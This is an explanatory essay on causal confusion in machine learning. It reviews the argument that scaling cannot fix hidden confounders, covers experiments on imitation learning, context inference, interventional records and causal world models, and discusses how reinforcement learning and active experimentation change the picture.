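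These trials are interventions, since the program's choices determine what happens next, not the expert's. They also require a score for each run and a place where failure is harmless, so a car that might ignore pedestrians would need a simulator. For the video games, another network first had to break the picture into separate variables. When de Haan and colleagues deliberately mixed the variables of the hill task, the results got worse. They had also added the tests' misleading variables themselves, and they left realistic driving for later work.

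### The argument that more data will not help

Kirk and Krueger (2022) argued in *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis* that much larger models and more varied data would not remove the problem if the data omit the hidden variable. Their example was shorts and ice cream, but the argument applies equally to text.

Suppose that 90% of British writers who use the word "football" mean soccer, and 10% of American writers do. A model that sees only this word, and has trained on equal numbers of examples from both countries, will estimate a 50% chance of soccer. That is wrong for both countries. As with the ice cream diary, more text in the same proportions will not help. Adding British text moves the average, but it will not reach 90% while any American text remains. With x for the word and z for the country, the estimate is right only where P(z | x) is the same as in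 the training data, unless somebody labels each text with its country. (Kirk and Krueger's own formula uses P(z) instead of P(z | x), as if for an intervention. The slip does not affect their conclusion, because both quantities change from place to place.)

When developers train a model on fixed records and then let it act, its actions can break the associations it learned, as with the pneumonia forecasts. Kirk and Krueger cite a version of this problem in language models. A person who writes down an answer often has information that the text does not contain, so in recorded text the answer is evidence about the facts. When a model generates a wrong answer, it bases its later text on that answer as if it were the same kind of evidence, and later errors build on the first.

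They did not claim to show how serious the problem was in practice. They called for experiments on whether the confusion is less severe in larger models, and left open whether fine-tuning (further training after the main stage) could correct it.

### Larger imitation models

Four years later, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) ran one such experiment in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, training models to imitate more than 8,300 hours of people playing video games. The largest model had 1.2 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In a simple test problem, more data and deeper networks led to policies that relied more on real causes, at least for certain kinds of causal reasoning. They found a similar pattern in the large game-playing models.

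This is good evidence against the idea that scale never helps, but it does not refute Kirk and Krueger's argument, which requires a hidden variable. In a video game, the reason for a player's move is usually on the screen. The pedestrian is also visible in the brake-light example, and only the pedestrian predicts the braking at the instant it starts, because the light is still off. Such moments are rare in the recordings, so a small model can score well without learning from them, while a larger model with more examples can reduce its error further by learning them too.

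More training data does not help if the shortcut never fails in that data. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes a robot controller in which copying an input reproduces part of the correct output exactly, so no amount of data of the same kind would remove that shortcut.

### Inferring the hidden variable from context

A reader of Kirk and Krueger's essay objected that a neural network can discover variables that nobody recorded. Suppose the text before "football" contains the spelling "colour", which 95% of the British writers and 5% of the American writers use. The chance that the writer is British rises from 50% to 95%, and the estimated chance that "football" means soccer rises from 50% to 86%. Ordinary training encourages this inference because the inference makes predictions more accurate, and nobody has to label the writers' countries.

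Kirk and Krueger's claim that models need such labels is therefore too strong for text, because the surrounding words often serve the same purpose. A model that reads a whole page has much more information about its setting than one that reads a single word. But context can also mislead, as when Yu and colleagues' program treated the word "Amazon" as a sign of praise.

A model that can infer a hidden variable can still be wrong about the effect of an intervention. If an editor converts an American article to British spelling, a model that uses spelling to infer the writer's nationality will take the writer for British and misread "football" as soccer. Spelling and meaning are associated in the training data, but changing the spelling does not change what the writer meant.

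Kirk and Krueger wrote in their reply that a model trained on fixed data can form hypotheses about hidden variables but cannot determine which are correct without labels or interventions. The reader had mentioned Mendel, who inferred the factors of heredity without observing them. They answered that Mendel had needed to intervene to do so, and he did choose which pea plants to cross.

### Learning to experiment from records

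Text also describes interventions. A language model's training data include scientific papers and accounts of people fixing computer programs, often with explanations of why something worked. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that the results of an experiment remain experimental data when somebody reads about them. They were answering Pearl, who had argued that a system that only optimises some property of its data can learn only associations.

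One experiment used simulated worlds of five variables, A to E, whose causal diagram changed each time. An expert program set each variable in turn, observed the effect on the others, and then chose the best way to raise a target variable. A network learned only by imitating records of the expert. In all of those records, D had no influence on E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network act in worlds where E depended mainly on D. It carried out the experiments, found the link and earned nearly the highest possible reward. Its choices were much closer to the expert's than those made by rules based on correlations.

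The network had learned a method of finding causes, which it applied by intervening in each new world. Further tests showed that observation alone was not enough. The result therefore provides little evidence about a model that has to answer from existing records.

In another of their games, the rewarded object differed from the rest in colour, shape and texture, so it was impossible to tell from the rewards alone which feature mattered. Networks that also learned to predict sentences about the object's shape later chose by shape when the three features no longer occurred together, and networks trained on sentences about texture chose by texture. The explanations resolved an ambiguity in the examples, much as a caption could have helped the network in the star and moon experiment learn to ignore location.

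Lampinen and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. They gave it four worked examples of a similar game, in which experiments revealed that one of two features mattered. The model could then handle a game where a third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The test was small, and the researchers had picked examples that worked well for the first two features. They warned that confounding remains a challenge for passive learners, and expected models that learn by acting to develop more reliable strategies.

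### When observational and interventional records conflict

A model that cannot run experiments may still have access to records of them. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, tested whether a network would use such records. In Xun's artificial worlds, X raises Y, but a hidden confounder makes high values of X occur with low values of Y. A small network of the kind used for language models, with 25.7 million parameters, read four records from a world and then predicted Y after X was set to x, written do(X = x).

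When the four records were observational, training on more interventional examples did not help. Xun raised their share from none to all, and the network got the direction of the effect right in between 20% and 50% of worlds, with no upward trend. The predicted effect grew larger but kept the wrong sign. Xun then used only interventional training examples and varied the records that came before the question, with these results in 50 worlds:

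| Records before the question | Right direction | Almost no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Half observational, half interventions on X | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions on X | 41 | 5 | 4 |

Four wrong answers are about as many as noise in the records would produce. In a smaller test of the network trained on mixed records, it got the direction right in four of eight worlds when the interventional records were doubled, and in seven of nine when the observational records were removed instead. The network could evidently use the results of interventions, but it often followed the misleading correlation when the records contained both.

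The score of 41 is probably inflated, because X raised Y in all 50 test worlds and Xun found that the networks had learned a general tendency to predict positive effects. A larger version with 0.93 billion parameters did worse with interventional records alone, finding the right direction in 14 worlds and almost no effect in 33. With mixed records, it still reversed the effect about 32% of the time. All these networks processed numbers from simulated worlds instead of ordinary prose, so a commercial language model might behave differently. The experiment does show that adding interventional records to the training data does not guarantee that a model will use such evidence correctly.

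### What a system that adapts must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) assumed that a system already copes with many changes and asked what it must have learned.

In this set-up, the system makes a decision, sometimes after observing some variables. Its payoff depends on the decision and on the state of the world. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that does not depend on any other variable, such as fixing it at one value, adding a constant or swapping yes and no. A mixture applies several of these interventions, each with a chosen probability. The system receives a description of the mixture but cannot practise under it. Its regret, δ, is the best possible average payoff minus the average payoff it achieves.

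Richens and Everitt proved that, for almost all such tasks, if δ is zero under every mixture of local interventions, the system's decisions determine the causal diagram and the probabilities of all variables that influence the payoff. If δ is small but not zero, the decisions determine an approximate causal model, whose errors grow roughly in proportion to δ. They also proved the converse, that a sufficiently accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions under these interventions.

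The main assumptions are:

- The decision does not change anything in the world that affects the payoff. Diagnosing a patient from a scan fits this condition, but driving a car does not.
- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the world. Otherwise, one fixed decision could be best everywhere.
- The diagram includes every common cause of its variables, even those the system can't observe, and each variable has a finite number of values.
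- The payoff rule is known.

"Almost all" leaves out tasks whose probabilities happen to balance so exactly that changing some variable never affects the average payoff.

An invented example shows how decisions can reveal causes. The owner of a park kiosk gains £100 by opening on a busy day and loses £100 by opening on a quiet one, so she opens if the chance of a busy day is above one half. We tell her that a concert will definitely take place, and that with probability p we will also bring in enough visitors to make the day busy. Suppose she starts to open when p reaches 0.25. If q is the chance of a busy day with the concert alone, then

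0.25 + 0.75q = 0.5

so q is one third. If we cancel the concert and she starts to open only at p = 0.375, the same calculation gives 0.2. Provided that her decisions are the best possible, we have learned that the concert raises the chance of a busy day from 20% to 33%, without asking her anything about concerts. The proof uses the same idea, searching for the mixtures at which the best decision changes.

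This is a strong result, but it does not show that training on text produces such a system. Richens and Everitt say that a system cannot learn a causal model if its training data do not determine one. As with the mouse skulls, a larger model would not help if two causal diagrams fit all the records equally well. The theorem therefore supports Kirk and Krueger on data with an undetectable confounder. It also supports their critics in one respect, because a language model that adapted well to every such change would have to contain causal knowledge, however it acquired that knowledge.

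A model needs much less to cope with a few changes. It may carry over to another state or hospital, as many of Nastl and Hardt's did, even if it has learned only part of a causal model or none. Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to tasks like driving, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper on such tasks.

### Models that learn by acting

Kirk and Krueger wrote about systems that learn mostly from fixed data. Developers still train today's leading language models on a vast collection of text first, but then add a good deal of reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a computer program, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Many models can also run code, search the web and use other tools, then read the results before choosing the next step.

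Training a model on the results of its own actions removes one source of confounding found in recordings of human behaviour. A human driver may brake because of a noise that the camera did not record. The model's choice depends only on its input and on chance, so it can learn the effects of its actions in the training setting without hidden confounding. But if it always takes the same action in a given situation, it learns nothing about the alternatives.

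A model can also get better at choosing experiments by doing them. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to propose interventions in simulated systems. They tried four proposals at a time and trained the model to prefer the most informative one to the least informative. In a system of five variables, the median error in the estimated causal relations was 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a standard statistical method of choosing experiments. The comparison may favour their method, because it ran all four proposals in the simulated system before choosing one. They also gave the model the causal diagram at the start, so it only had to estimate how strongly and in what way each cause acted.

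Learning by acting also has limits. A model can repair thousands of programs in training, but it can't run thousands of economies or hospitals, and what it learns from programs may not apply to them. The score used in training can also be confounded. When a task has no automatic check, developers often score answers with a second model trained to predict which ones people prefer. *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* found that such models can pick up misleading cues in three simulated robot tasks, including feeding a person and scratching an itch. Kirk and Krueger doubted that this result extends to other settings, because the models had little data and no earlier training.

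The mathematical part of the 2022 argument is still correct. If a model's input contains no information about a hidden variable, pooling more records cannot give the right prediction in every setting, and records alone do not generally reveal the effect of an intervention. The argument is weaker when applied to actual AI systems, because context often reveals the setting, text describes many experiments, and models now carry out some of their own. None of these helps with a question that nobody has tested and the model cannot test. A language model could probably explain why asthma patients in the pneumonia records died less often, since doctors have written about that case. If it had only the records of a new treatment, and they did not include the doctors' reasons for choosing it, it would lack the same kind of information as the neural networks of the 1990s.
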